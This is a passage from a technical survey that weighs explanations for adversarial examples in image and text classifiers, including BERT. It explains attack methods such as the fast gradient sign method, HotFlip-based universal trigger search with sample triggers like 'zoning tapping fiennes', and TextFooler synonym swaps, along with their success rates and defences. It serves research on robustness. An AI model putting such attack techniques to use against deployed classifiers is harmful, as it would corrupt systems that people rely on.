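The view goes back to work on images. According to Tanay and Griffin, Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that small pockets of misclassified images lie near every image. Szegedy's group compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number, although a real number picked at random is almost never rational. The group suspected that deep networks could have such pockets because the networks are highly non-linear.

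Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Take a linear classifier with the score $w \cdot x$, where $x$ lists the $n$ pixel values of an image. An attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, which can be less than the smallest step that an image file records. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from every pixel with a negative one. If the weights have an average size of $m$, the score rises by

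$$\epsilon\, m\, n.$$

The limit on the change to each pixel doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the effect on the score grows with $n$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 0.1$, the score of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels can change by 0.78, and the score of a photograph with 150,528 values by 151. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking material, because the classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights even if the image contains much stronger patterns.

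Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common deep networks are close to linear because nearly linear networks are easier to train. If so, the gradient at the original image should be enough to find a harmful change. Their fast gradient sign method takes a single step, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 made a linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of the test images. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits because each pixel essentially shows either ink or no ink.

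Goodfellow et al. then trained maxout networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, and the error under attack fell to 17.9%. Training with random noise on the pixels left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. The linear explanation accounts for the difference, because the effects of random pixel changes on a weighted sum mostly cancel. But the network trained on attacked digits was far less fragile despite having the same nearly linear units, so fragility evidently depends heavily on which weights training finds.

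### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin object that the score itself also grows with the number of pixels. For a linear classifier with a score gap of $s$, the smallest change per pixel that flips the label is

$$\epsilon = \frac{|s|}{m\,n}.$$

If the gap is 1 for a digit with 784 pixels and the weights have an average size of 0.1, each pixel must change by 0.013 to close the gap. A photograph with 150,528 values has 192 times as many inputs. If its values and weights are distributed in the same way, the gap is also about 192 times as large, so each value must still change by 0.013.

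They tested this with two linear support vector machines that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. One used the original images, 28 pixels a side, and the other used the same images enlarged to 200 pixels a side, with a little random noise added in both cases. Both classifiers had an error of 2.7%. Making them mislabel 99% of the test digits took changes with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is a typical change of 0.16 per pixel in the small images and 0.155 in the large ones, so the attack was about as visible at either size.

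Deep networks may behave differently. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked image networks at 64 and 400 pixels a side and found that successful changes had nearly the same Euclidean length at both sizes, so the change per pixel at 400 was about a sixth of that at 64. A larger photograph contains new detail, unlike an enlarged digit, and a network may come to rely on that detail. The digit experiment therefore refutes the claim that dimension alone makes a classifier fragile, but it doesn't show that dimension is harmless for deep networks.

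A linear classifier can also have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin trained one on the half-noisy images from their tilting test, but without replacing any with pure noise. The classifier gave the left half weights near zero and the right half equal weights. To flip its label, an attacker has to turn the right half from black through grey towards white, a change that would also lead a person to relabel the image. On the handwritten digits, the changes that fooled linear classifiers were easy to see and resembled the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on photographs look like noise.

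Linear behaviour lets small changes add up, but the formula shows that this is not enough to make the harmful change per pixel small. The score gap must also be small compared with $m\,n$, the sum of the sizes of all the weights, which happens when many of the weights do not help to tell the classes apart. The tilted classifier from earlier, with weights of 1 and 57.3, had a score gap of 1 at the centre of its class, so a change of 1/58.3, or 0.017, in each coordinate flips the label. Without the tilt, the change would have to be 1.

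*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that networks are linear enough for the linear explanation to hold. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper finds where along a straight line a network passes from one piece to the next. If the linear explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the networks changed pieces more often along the fast gradient direction than along random ones. This rules out exact linearity but not approximate linearity, since a network can pass through many pieces with almost the same slope. The success of a single gradient step suggests that the slope often stays similar enough for a linear approximation to work.

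Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that one strongly non-linear family of models, networks whose units respond only near a stored point, resists attacks. Nar and colleagues reply that support vector machines built on the same idea also differ from ordinary neural networks in how they are trained. The training problem for these support vector machines has a single solution regardless of the method used to find it, so the comparison cannot show that non-linearity is what protects them.

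The argument also needs adjusting for text. An image attacker can choose the sign of each pixel's change independently. A word swap changes hundreds of embedding entries at once, but the attacker has to choose the new word from a list, such as TextFooler's 50 candidates per word, and it may be that none of them moves the embedding in the most harmful direction.

### Features that gather at their class averages

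Measurements of the last layer give the encoder view better support. If training continues after a network labels all its training samples correctly, the feature vectors often settle into a pattern called neural collapse, which *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) describes as well documented in deep networks. The feature vectors of each class gather at their class average. The averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible, and the weight vectors of the classification head line up with them. The head then assigns each input to the class with the nearest average.

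With three classes, the averages form a star with three arms at 120° to each other. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, which requires a feature space of at least $K-1$ dimensions. If the averages lie at distance $r$ from the centre, two of them are $r\sqrt{2K/(K-1)}$ apart. The hyperplane runs halfway between them, so the feature margin is

$$r\sqrt{\frac{K}{2(K-1)}}.$$

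This is $r$ for two classes and $0.75\,r$ for ten. No other arrangement of $K$ points at distance $r$ from the centre puts the closest two farther apart, so every training sample in a fully collapsed network has the widest feature margin possible for vectors of that length. The two balls of Sutton and colleagues are the opposite case, because they are wide and almost touch.

Collapse also counts against the idea that the bias tilts the hyperplane, because under collapse the weights line up with the centred class averages. In the example with samples at (11, 1) and (9, 1), the class averages differ only in the first coordinate, so these weights would be proportional to (1, 0), but training ended with weights of (1, −5).

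### Attacks on collapsed networks

The discoverers of neural collapse expected it to make networks more robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, using two kinds of convolutional network trained on small photographs for 400 passes through the data. They attacked the training images with ten gradient steps, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. For an image with 3,072 values, the Euclidean length of such a change is at most 1.74.

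The attack reduced accuracy to zero and destroyed the pattern, while random noise of the same size left the pattern almost intact. When the researchers grouped the attacked images by the label the network now gave them, the average feature vector of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the original average of that class. The feature vectors had jumped from one class to another, even though the attack was designed only to make the correct label less likely, without targeting a particular wrong one. In another test, the attack was designed to turn each class into the next one on a list, and it succeeded on every image. The features ended up around the averages of the intended classes, though they were more scattered and lay at varying distances from the centre.

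These leaps are partly due to the attack, which keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped. A smaller change might have moved the feature vector just across the hyperplane. But if the training features have collapsed, even the shortest path across it covers half the distance between two class averages. The encoder must have magnified the change a great deal in a few directions, though it did not magnify noise this way.

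To find where in the network this happens, Su and colleagues also computed the class averages at each layer and labelled each attacked image by the nearest one. In the early layers, this labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, and the attacked images were clustered about as tightly as the originals. The accuracy disappeared in later layers, so the damage builds up as the images pass through the encoder.

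Neural collapse is a pattern among training samples, and Su and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that it does not hold on new images. This matters for the hyperplane-margin explanation because attackers usually target new inputs, and a new image may lie closer to the hyperplane than any training image.

### Does a text classifier collapse?

There is some evidence that text classifiers develop a similar pattern. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, proved that deep transformers with a penalty on large weights reach their lowest loss when the features are approximately collapsed. The deviation from full collapse shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ here is the number of blocks, so halving it takes four times the depth. The proof covers simplified transformers and equally large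 classes, and it requires identical texts to always have the same label. Súkeník and colleagues consider this realistic for sentiment analysis and spam detection, but not for training a language model to predict the next word, because many words can follow the same text.

They also trained small transformers with 2 to 34 blocks on IMDB film reviews for 5,000 passes. Deeper networks came closer to collapse. Some runs were unstable, and the results include only those that converged.

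The proof relies on a property of networks in which each block adds a small correction to its input. Suppose a network has to turn the number 1 into $e^5$, or about 148. A single block needs a weight of 147, which is about 21,700 when squared. A hundred blocks that each multiply by about 1.05 do the same with squared weights that sum to only 0.26. A deep network can thus move its training samples to the ideal positions with almost no weight penalty. For the same reason, the penalty barely restrains the encoder from stretching distances. Theories of collapse also usually treat the feature vectors as variables that training can set freely, and Su and colleagues point out that such a model seems unable to describe the effect of changing the input.

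In *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022) fine-tuned a pretrained BERT on four two-class tasks, including judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. At each layer, they measured how often the network's label differed from that of the nearest class average. They report that BERT, like image networks, moves towards this nearest-centre rule, and more so in its deeper layers.

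This is weaker evidence than the image results. A classifier can follow the nearest-centre rule while its classes are still wide and almost touching, so agreement with the rule does not establish a wide margin. Ben-Shaul and Dekel also trained for ten passes, while Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four. *Linguistic Collapse* lists training past zero error as a condition for collapse, and a text classifier that stops early may never reach zero error.

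### A wide feature margin that did not help

If the encoder magnifies small changes, widening the margin among the features should not be enough to widen it in the input space. When Nar and colleagues first applied differential training, with its logarithmic loss, to neural networks, the margin in the input space stayed small. One reason they give is that nothing in the loss keeps the encoder's Lipschitz constant small, so the margin can be wide in the last layer but very narrow in the input.

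The loss even rewards stretching. If the encoder doubles all its outputs, the feature margin doubles and the loss falls, but every input keeps its label and an attacker needs exactly the same change as before. The squared error that they used instead,

$$\sum_i \sum_j \big(w\cdot\varphi(x_i)-w\cdot\varphi(y_j)-1\big)^2,$$

removes this incentive, because it also penalises differences larger than 1. Here $\varphi$ is the encoder, and $x_i$ and $y_j$ are samples from opposite classes. In a small test with points in a plane, a network trained with cross-entropy drew its boundary almost against the points, while one trained with the new loss left a wide gap. This was also the loss that made the network for planes and horses more robust.

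Nar and colleagues do not report how wide the feature margins were in the failed attempts or how much the encoders stretched distances. Their explanation is plausible and fits the inequality between the two margins, but they did not test it directly.

### Two weak points in a text classifier

When an edit changes a word, the embedding layer turns the changed word into a new vector, and the hidden layers turn the text's vectors into features for the classification head. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* (2018) attributes adversarial examples to both stages.

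The study used synonyms to attack Naive Bayes, an LSTM, a shallow convolutional network that reads words, and a deep one that reads characters. At each step, the attack tried replacing each word with each of its 15 nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors and kept the swap that helped most. It could replace up to half the words, as long as the average word vector stayed close to the original. For reviews and news, the new text also had to be about as probable as the original under a language model. The table gives the percentage accuracy before and under attack.

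| Task | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word network | Character network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filtering | 97.1 → 15.1 | 99.1 → 39.8 | 99.7 → 64.5 | not reported |
| Yelp reviews | 87.9 → 9.0 | 95.3 → 24.0 | 94.9 → 39.0 | 95.1 → 53.0 |
| Fake news detection | 91.0 → 9.0 | 93.0 → 37.0 | 96.0 → 71.0 | 93.4 → 11.0 |

When the attack picked its swaps at random, no classifier lost more than seven percentage points.

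Naive Bayes had the lowest accuracy under attack on every task, although the study's abstract describes linear classifiers as less affected. Magnification by hidden layers can't explain this result, because Naive Bayes has no hidden layers. It gives each word a fixed number, the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in one class than in the other, and adds the numbers up. Suppose "definitely" makes up 3 in 10,000 words of positive reviews and 2 in 10,000 words of negative ones, and "certainly" has the opposite frequencies. Replacing "definitely" with "certainly" then lowers the score for "positive" by $2\log 1.5$, or 0.81. Eight such swaps lower it by 6.5, enough to overturn odds of 600 to 1.

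This is the linear explanation applied to words instead of pixels. Such differences between synonyms can arise by chance, because a large vocabulary contains many rare words. They can also reflect real differences in context, since "awfully" may come before "great" in one review and "bad" in another.

The linear explanation predicts that longer texts are easier to attack if the score gap does not grow with length. Jin and colleagues' results with TextFooler allow a rough check. Going by the averages, TextFooler changed about three words in a one-sentence film review and between seven and thirteen, depending on the classifier, in a full-length review about eleven times as long. The number of changed words grew much less than the length did, so the truth seems to lie between Goodfellow's argument and Tanay and Griffin's objection. The comparison is loose, because the reviews came from different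 collections and a long review gives the attack more words to choose from.

The evidence for the hidden layers is less direct. *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* argues that these layers resemble those of image classifiers and so share their weaknesses. A swap can push the text's representation into a region that training never covered.

The transfer results on Yelp suggest that some of the weakness comes from how a classifier represents words. Of the texts that fooled the LSTM, the word network labelled 64% correctly and the character network 83%. Texts made against Naive Bayes or the word network also hurt the other word-based classifiers more than the character network. But no experiment held one stage fixed while changing the other, so the results don't show how much each contributes.

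Not all the altered texts are clean adversarial examples, either. Human judges labelled 87% of the altered Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 93% of the originals. For fake news, they labelled only 58% of the altered texts and 64% of the originals correctly, when guessing would give about 50%. Some swaps clearly changed the meaning, such as replacing "worst" with "largest" in a review of a Thai restaurant.

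Measuring the two stages separately would be more informative. For each successful swap, one could record how far the embeddings move and, layer by layer, how far the representation moves compared with the distance between class averages. If "certainly" and "definitely" have distant embeddings, the magnification happens before the hidden layers, and moving synonyms' embeddings closer together would help. If the embeddings are close but the features end up far apart, the hidden layers magnify the change.

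### Two descriptions of one fact

Supporters of the hyperplane view can accept most of this evidence and still say that the boundary is too close. Nar and colleagues describe adversarial examples as a sign of a poor margin between the decision boundary and the samples, and in the input space that is true by definition. Let $r$ be the input margin of a text, measured in embedding distance, and $m$ its feature margin. A change of length $r$ reaches the boundary, so the encoder must stretch that change by a factor of at least

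$$\frac{m}{r}.$$

As before, if we rescale the features and adjust the head's weights to compensate, $m$ and this factor change in the same proportion, but every label and the input margin stay the same. So whether the hyperplane is "too close" or the encoder "stretches too much" depends only on the units chosen for the features, unless we compare the feature margin with some other distance in feature space.

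That comparison matters when someone tries to repair the classifier. If a different hyperplane could lie much farther from the feature vectors, retraining the head may be enough. In BERT with two classes, the head has only 1,536 weights. If the features have collapsed and the hyperplane already runs halfway between the class averages, no new head can increase that distance on the training texts, so the encoder has to change.

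Su and colleagues repaired the encoder for images by training the same kinds of network on attacked images. These networks also collapsed, with class averages as evenly spread as in ordinary networks, but the feature vectors of attacked training images now gathered, somewhat more loosely, around the average of their correct class. The two sets of networks had the same geometry in front of the head and differed in how far an attack could move an image within it. Training with TRADES, which penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and its attacked version, made networks robust without any collapse. Evenly spread class averages are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

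## The view that classifiers learn misleading cues or fail on unusual text

Su and colleagues made image networks more robust by changing the training data, so the data may be part of the problem. One explanation for adversarial examples is that training texts contain cues that predict the label but mean little to people, and an attacker only has to alter those cues. Another is that attacks produce texts unlike any in the training set, and training did not determine how the classifier should treat them.

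### Cues that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the first explanation its best-known form, for images. They call any function $f$ that turns an input into a number a feature, and scale it to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker may change every input by a small amount $\delta$:

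$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_\delta\, y f(x+\delta)\big] > 0.$$

Suppose that 80% of positive film reviews and 20% of negative ones contain the word "cinematography", and that $f$ is 1 if the word is present and −1 otherwise. The average of $y f(x)$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a classifier that uses only this feature is right 80% of the time. The feature is useful but not robust, because an attacker can add or remove the word without changing the verdict of the review, which makes the worst case of $y f(x)$ equal to −1 for every review.

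Training rewards every useful feature, whether or not it is robust, so Ilyas and colleagues argue that adversarial examples come from real patterns in the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues' *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) notes that researchers had mostly blamed fragility on flaws in the models, such as poor margins, and expected better models not to be fragile.

A classifier that relies on a fragile cue also has its boundary close to many samples, so distance to the boundary alone cannot distinguish this view from the hyperplane-margin explanation. The two explanations differ on whether the direction that fools the classifier carries information about new samples, and in Tanay and Griffin's account of tilting it carries little or none.

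### Learning from wrong labels

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images, then slightly altered each training image so that the network assigned it to a target class, and relabeled the image with that class. For example, an altered picture of a dog that the network classified as a cat was labeled "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They then trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

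They chose the target classes in two ways. In one version, they picked the classes at random, so what people see in an image was unrelated to its label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as always moving to the next class on the list, so what people see was consistently paired with the wrong label. The table gives percentage accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect".

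| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The alterations apparently contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help to recognise them. If the alterations had exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the second would have learned nothing useful for classifying real photographs.

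Other researchers have replicated the experiment. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, ran the random version on five medical image datasets and did better than guessing on all of them. On tissue samples, accuracy was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing.

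### Objections to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, gives a simpler explanation for some of the accuracy in the random version. Pushing an image towards "cat" may also add faint traces of what people recognise as a cat. With random labels, nothing else visible predicts the label, so a network can learn from these traces. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features and reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the random version. In the fixed version it reached 6.8%, worse than guessing, because the visible content of each image outweighs the traces and points to the wrong class. The fixed version is therefore the stronger evidence, and the medical results, which come from random labels, may be partly due to such traces.

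Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations aren't needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label all 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% on the test set. Wallace interprets this to mean that the wrong labels contain information about the first network, and that the second network partly reconstructs the first.

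Engstrom and colleagues reply that this is close to their own view. If the first network mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the second can learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true. The second network can do well on real images only if what it copies is useful there.

The most informative objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He searched for alterations that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starts, still give the correct label. Such alterations exist for nearly every image. They fooled their target 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, whereas alterations from the usual method fooled a new network 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-label experiment with them, accuracy on real images was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for the usual method. The new network had learned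 to match the visible content to the wrong labels. Wallace's account has trouble explaining this result, since these labels also came from a trained network and should have leaked just as much information.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile cues to learn. Each image was entirely black or entirely white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A network that had fitted 99.9% of the training labels changed its prediction on almost all test images after changes of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so fitting the wrong labels caused the fragility. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier tilted for the same reason.

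Adversarial examples of both kinds exist, and their shares depend on the size of the attack. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of a network on CIFAR-10 and checked how much an attack on the original changed the copies' average output. They counted an image as specific to one network if the change was below a certain fraction of the usual difference between images of the two classes. With that fraction set at a tenth, 39.6% of successful attacks were specific to one network when each pixel value could change by 3/255 of its range, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. The smaller attack still cut the network's accuracy to 3.7%.

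They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights at which small shifts in the weights barely raise the loss, works only on the network-specific kind. It cut the network-specific share at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to manipulate the shared cues, measured as a Euclidean length, stayed at 0.38, while training on attacked images raised it to 1.61. The hyperplane-margin explanation is a natural account of the network-specific cases, where the boundary happens to run close to an image in one network but not in another.

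It is less clear whether the shared cues should be called features of the data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, built CIFAR-10 images that contained only fragile cues and trained networks on them in four ways, three of which use no labels. They then measured how well a linear classifier could sort images using what each network had learned. The least successful method reached 31% of the accuracy it achieved with the original images. For images containing only robust cues, the figure was 79%. They conclude that fragile cues are shortcuts for one kind of training. BERT learns mostly without labels before it is fine-tuned on labelled texts, so if the result carried over to text, BERT's fragile cues would come mainly from fine-tuning.

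In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose another explanation, that the cause lies in the encoder. A network may represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, so the directions for different features overlap. An attacker can slightly change many overlapping features, and their effects add up in the one that matters. A new network could learn from these alterations because they are mixtures of useful features. In toy networks that represented 100 features in 20 dimensions, vulnerability increased with overlap, and training on attacked inputs reduced the overlap. Nobody can yet control the amount of overlap in a full-sized network, so the main causal test has not been done.

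This evidence is all from images, but the experiment would be easy to run on text. One could use TextFooler to alter every positive film review until a classifier labels it negative, keep that label, and do the reverse with the negative reviews. A new classifier trained on these texts should score above 50% on ordinary reviews if the swapped words are shared cues, and well below 50% if they exploit quirks of the first classifier. The second outcome seems more likely for film reviews, since TextFooler's edits mostly failed to fool other models.

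### Universal triggers

The best evidence for misleading cues in text comes from universal triggers, which are short phrases that push almost any text towards one label. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, found them with a search based on HotFlip. The search puts a placeholder such as "the the the" in front of a batch of texts and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss for the desired wrong label, averaged over the batch. To replace a trigger word with embedding $e$, it looks for the word whose embedding $e'$ makes

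$$(e'-e)\cdot g$$

as small as possible, because this should lower the loss the most. It tries the best candidates at each position and repeats the process until the trigger stops improving.

Wallace and colleagues attacked an LSTM sentiment classifier for film-review sentences by putting trigger words in front of its inputs. They excluded openly emotional words such as "amazing" from the triggers. The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut accuracy on positive sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy on negative sentences from 86.6% to 23.6%. On positive sentences, a one-word trigger lowered accuracy to 46% and a ten-word trigger lowered it to 13%.

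The effect was much stronger on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for which a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the word "nobody" before the second sentence cut accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to between 0.03% and 0.5% in three models. "Championship" cut it to between 0.06% and 0.83%. The search for these words had used only two of the three models, but the third was just as vulnerable.

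To find out why, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{word},\,\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

This measure is zero if the word is unrelated to the label. If a third of all pairs were contradictions but 90% of those containing "nobody" were, it would be log 2.7, or about 1. The trigger words ranked very high on this measure, with "nobody" highest. The researchers then skipped the search and added the words most typical of contradictions. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" cut one model's accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.3%, 1.5% and 3.8% respectively. A reader might also associate "nobody" and "no" with contradiction, but would have no reason to associate "tv" with it.

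The same explanation accounts for where triggers fail. On pairs that were contradictions, the best triggers lowered accuracy by only about 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models recognise entailment by the words the two sentences share, and a fixed trigger cannot add shared words to every pair. But in question answering, words typical of the right kind of answer made poor triggers, so simple links between words and labels don't explain every case.

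Researchers later tried to make triggers less conspicuous than "zoning tapping fiennes". *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) presents triggers that look natural to people. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, kept the 2019 search but allowed only common sequences of word types, such as an adverb followed by an adjective and a noun, and penalised phrases to which the language model GPT-2 assigned low probability. Their triggers cut accuracy on positive film-review sentences from 91% to 4%, and on negative ones from 89% to 12%.

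The triggers include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "wondrously radiant vitality". A person who reads "irredeemably disgusting garbage" before some praise could well decide that the review is negative, or at least mixed. The researchers did not have people label the altered sentences. Adding "bad bad bad" cut accuracy on positive sentences to 38%. These triggers mostly exploit the ordinary meaning of words, so they are weaker evidence of misleading cues than the 2019 triggers.

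### Shared cues and transfer

If adversarial examples exploit cues in the data, they should fool any model trained on the same data. The hyperplane-margin explanation does not generally predict this, because two networks' boundaries can both be close to a sample but lie in different directions from it. It predicts that adversarial examples will transfer between models only under extra assumptions, as in Vardi and colleagues' theorem, where the harmful change depends only on the training set.

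For images, attacks transfer more often between networks that learn similar cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered images with shifted labels. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by ordinary attacks made against the original network.

How well text attacks transfer between models depends on the task. SNLI triggers transferred almost perfectly. Word swaps also transferred fairly well on sentence pairs, but on film reviews the edits of TextFooler and of Chattopadhyay and colleagues lost most of their effect against other models. Transfer is thus strongest on SNLI, where single words are known to reveal the label. Misleading cues explain much of the fragility there, but little of the damage word swaps do to film-review classifiers.

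If the cue explanation is right, better data should also make a classifier more robust without any change in the training method. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding each CIFAR-10 image from the features of a network trained on attacked images, so that it contained mainly robust cues. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% accuracy without attacks and 21.9% under attacks with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, compared with 95.3% and 0% for ordinary training on the original images. The gain was limited. In Crawford and colleagues' repetition, a network trained on such rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255, where training directly on attacked images gave 61.6%.

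Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly generated triggers, added them to training sentences and retrained the text classifier. After 100 rounds, accuracy under the trigger attack had risen from 3.0% to 48.8%, and accuracy on ordinary sentences had risen slightly. They take this as a sign that the weakness lay in the data. But retraining also moves the decision boundary, so someone who favors the margin explanation would expect the same improvement. A repair that leaves the classifier unchanged would better distinguish the two explanations.

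### Text unlike the training data

According to the second explanation, attacks push a text out of the small region that natural texts occupy, often called the data manifold. If so, moving the text back should restore its original label.

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022), from the Vietnamese research company VinAI, applies this idea to the vectors that a text classifier's encoder produces. The defence has two stages.

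1. It learns what natural vectors look like. A generator network produces artificial vectors while a second network tries to tell them from the vectors of real texts. The generator improves until its output closely resembles the real ones. It can produce several separate clusters, since natural texts may not form one connected region.
2. It replaces each new vector before classification. The defence samples vectors from the generator, looks for one close to that of the incoming text, and passes this stand-in to the classification head.

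Neither the encoder nor the head needs retraining, and the separating hyperplane stays exactly where it was.

VinAI first checked whether attacks push texts out of the natural region. The vectors of attacked texts were clearly farther from the generator's output than those of ordinary test texts. Replacing the same share of words with random synonyms left the distances almost unchanged, so swapping words alone does not make a text unusual in this sense.

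The researchers then attacked 1,000 test texts from each of three datasets with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and PWWS. On AG News, where the attacks could change up to 30% of the words, VinAI reports average gains in robustness of 23.0% for BERT and, for two other pretrained networks, 18.6% (RoBERTa) and 25.8% (XLNet). Accuracy on unaltered stories fell slightly. On IMDB and Yelp reviews, the defence beat its rivals in most cases, but all the models were easier to attack, which the researchers attribute to the length of the reviews.

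The distance check is weaker evidence than it looks. Attacked texts also differ from randomly edited ones because the attack keeps only edits that change the label. If each class forms a cluster of vectors with a gap in between, any text that has just crossed the hyperplane lies in the gap, far from natural texts. The hyperplane-margin explanation would therefore predict the same distance. Comparing attacked texts with natural texts that the classifier mislabels would help to tell the two explanations apart.

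The defence's ability to restore correct labels is stronger evidence, because the defence can work only if attacks move samples sideways out of the natural region. In the example of the tilted boundary, natural samples lie almost exactly on the horizontal axis, and moving the sample at (1, 0) off the axis to (1, −0.018) flips its label. Moving it back to the axis restores the label. If the boundary were upright, the attack would have to push the sample along the axis to the other side, say to (−0.01, 0). That point already lies among the natural positions, so moving it to the nearest one would not restore the label.

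This favours the account in which boundaries run close to samples in directions in which natural texts do not vary, as in boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model. It counts against the simple version of the hyperplane-margin explanation, in which a text's label flips because the text was a borderline case among natural texts. The boundary still matters, however, because a step in one of those directions changes the label only if there is a boundary nearby.

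Part of the gain may also come from randomness. The defence samples its stand-ins, so the scores may vary a little between queries, which would cause errors in attacks that rank words by score. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) cites studies in which randomising the input was enough to undo many adversarial texts. A fair test would compare the defence with one that adds random noise of the same size to the vectors without moving them towards natural text.

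### Rare words

A text can also be unusual simply because it contains words that the classifier has seldom seen. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* describes an earlier detection method, Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions, which assumes that attacks prefer words that were rare in the classifier's training set. Some of the swaps described earlier fit this assumption, such as "gargantuan" for "great" and "motorbike" for "ride", but others, such as "fully" for "totally", do not. A detector's assumption is weak evidence that rare words cause errors, and the case for that explanation rests more on how classifiers learn about words.

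If a word unrelated to sentiment occurs in three reviews of a training set with equally many positive and negative reviews, the probability that all three have the same label is 25%. If it occurs in twenty, the probability is about two in a million. A classifier can therefore easily learn a false association for a rare word, but hardly ever for a common one. An attacker who tries 50 candidate replacements for each word has a good chance of finding one that the classifier falsely associates with the wrong label.

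A chance association between a rare word and a label in the training reviews would not hold in new reviews, so it is not a useful feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense. Two models trained on the same reviews would often learn the same association, but models trained on different reviews from the same source would not. Replacing rare words with common synonyms before classification should then restore many of the original labels, while replacing the same number of common words should not. The hyperplane-margin explanation gives no reason to expect this difference.

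## How far samples lie from the boundary, and what random noise does

According to the hyperplane-margin explanation, class boundaries pass close to many samples. Attacks test this only indirectly, because they show whether a label flipped but not how far away the boundary was. The most direct measurements of this distance come from image classifiers, where a search can change every pixel freely.

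### Fifty directions around an image

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, that their networks classified correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest change that produces a wrong label. They then searched for the shortest such change at a right angle to the first, then at a right angle to both, and so on until they had 50 directions. They required every changed image to have valid pixel values. Some earlier studies had cut off invalid values afterwards, so the changes were no longer at right angles to each other.

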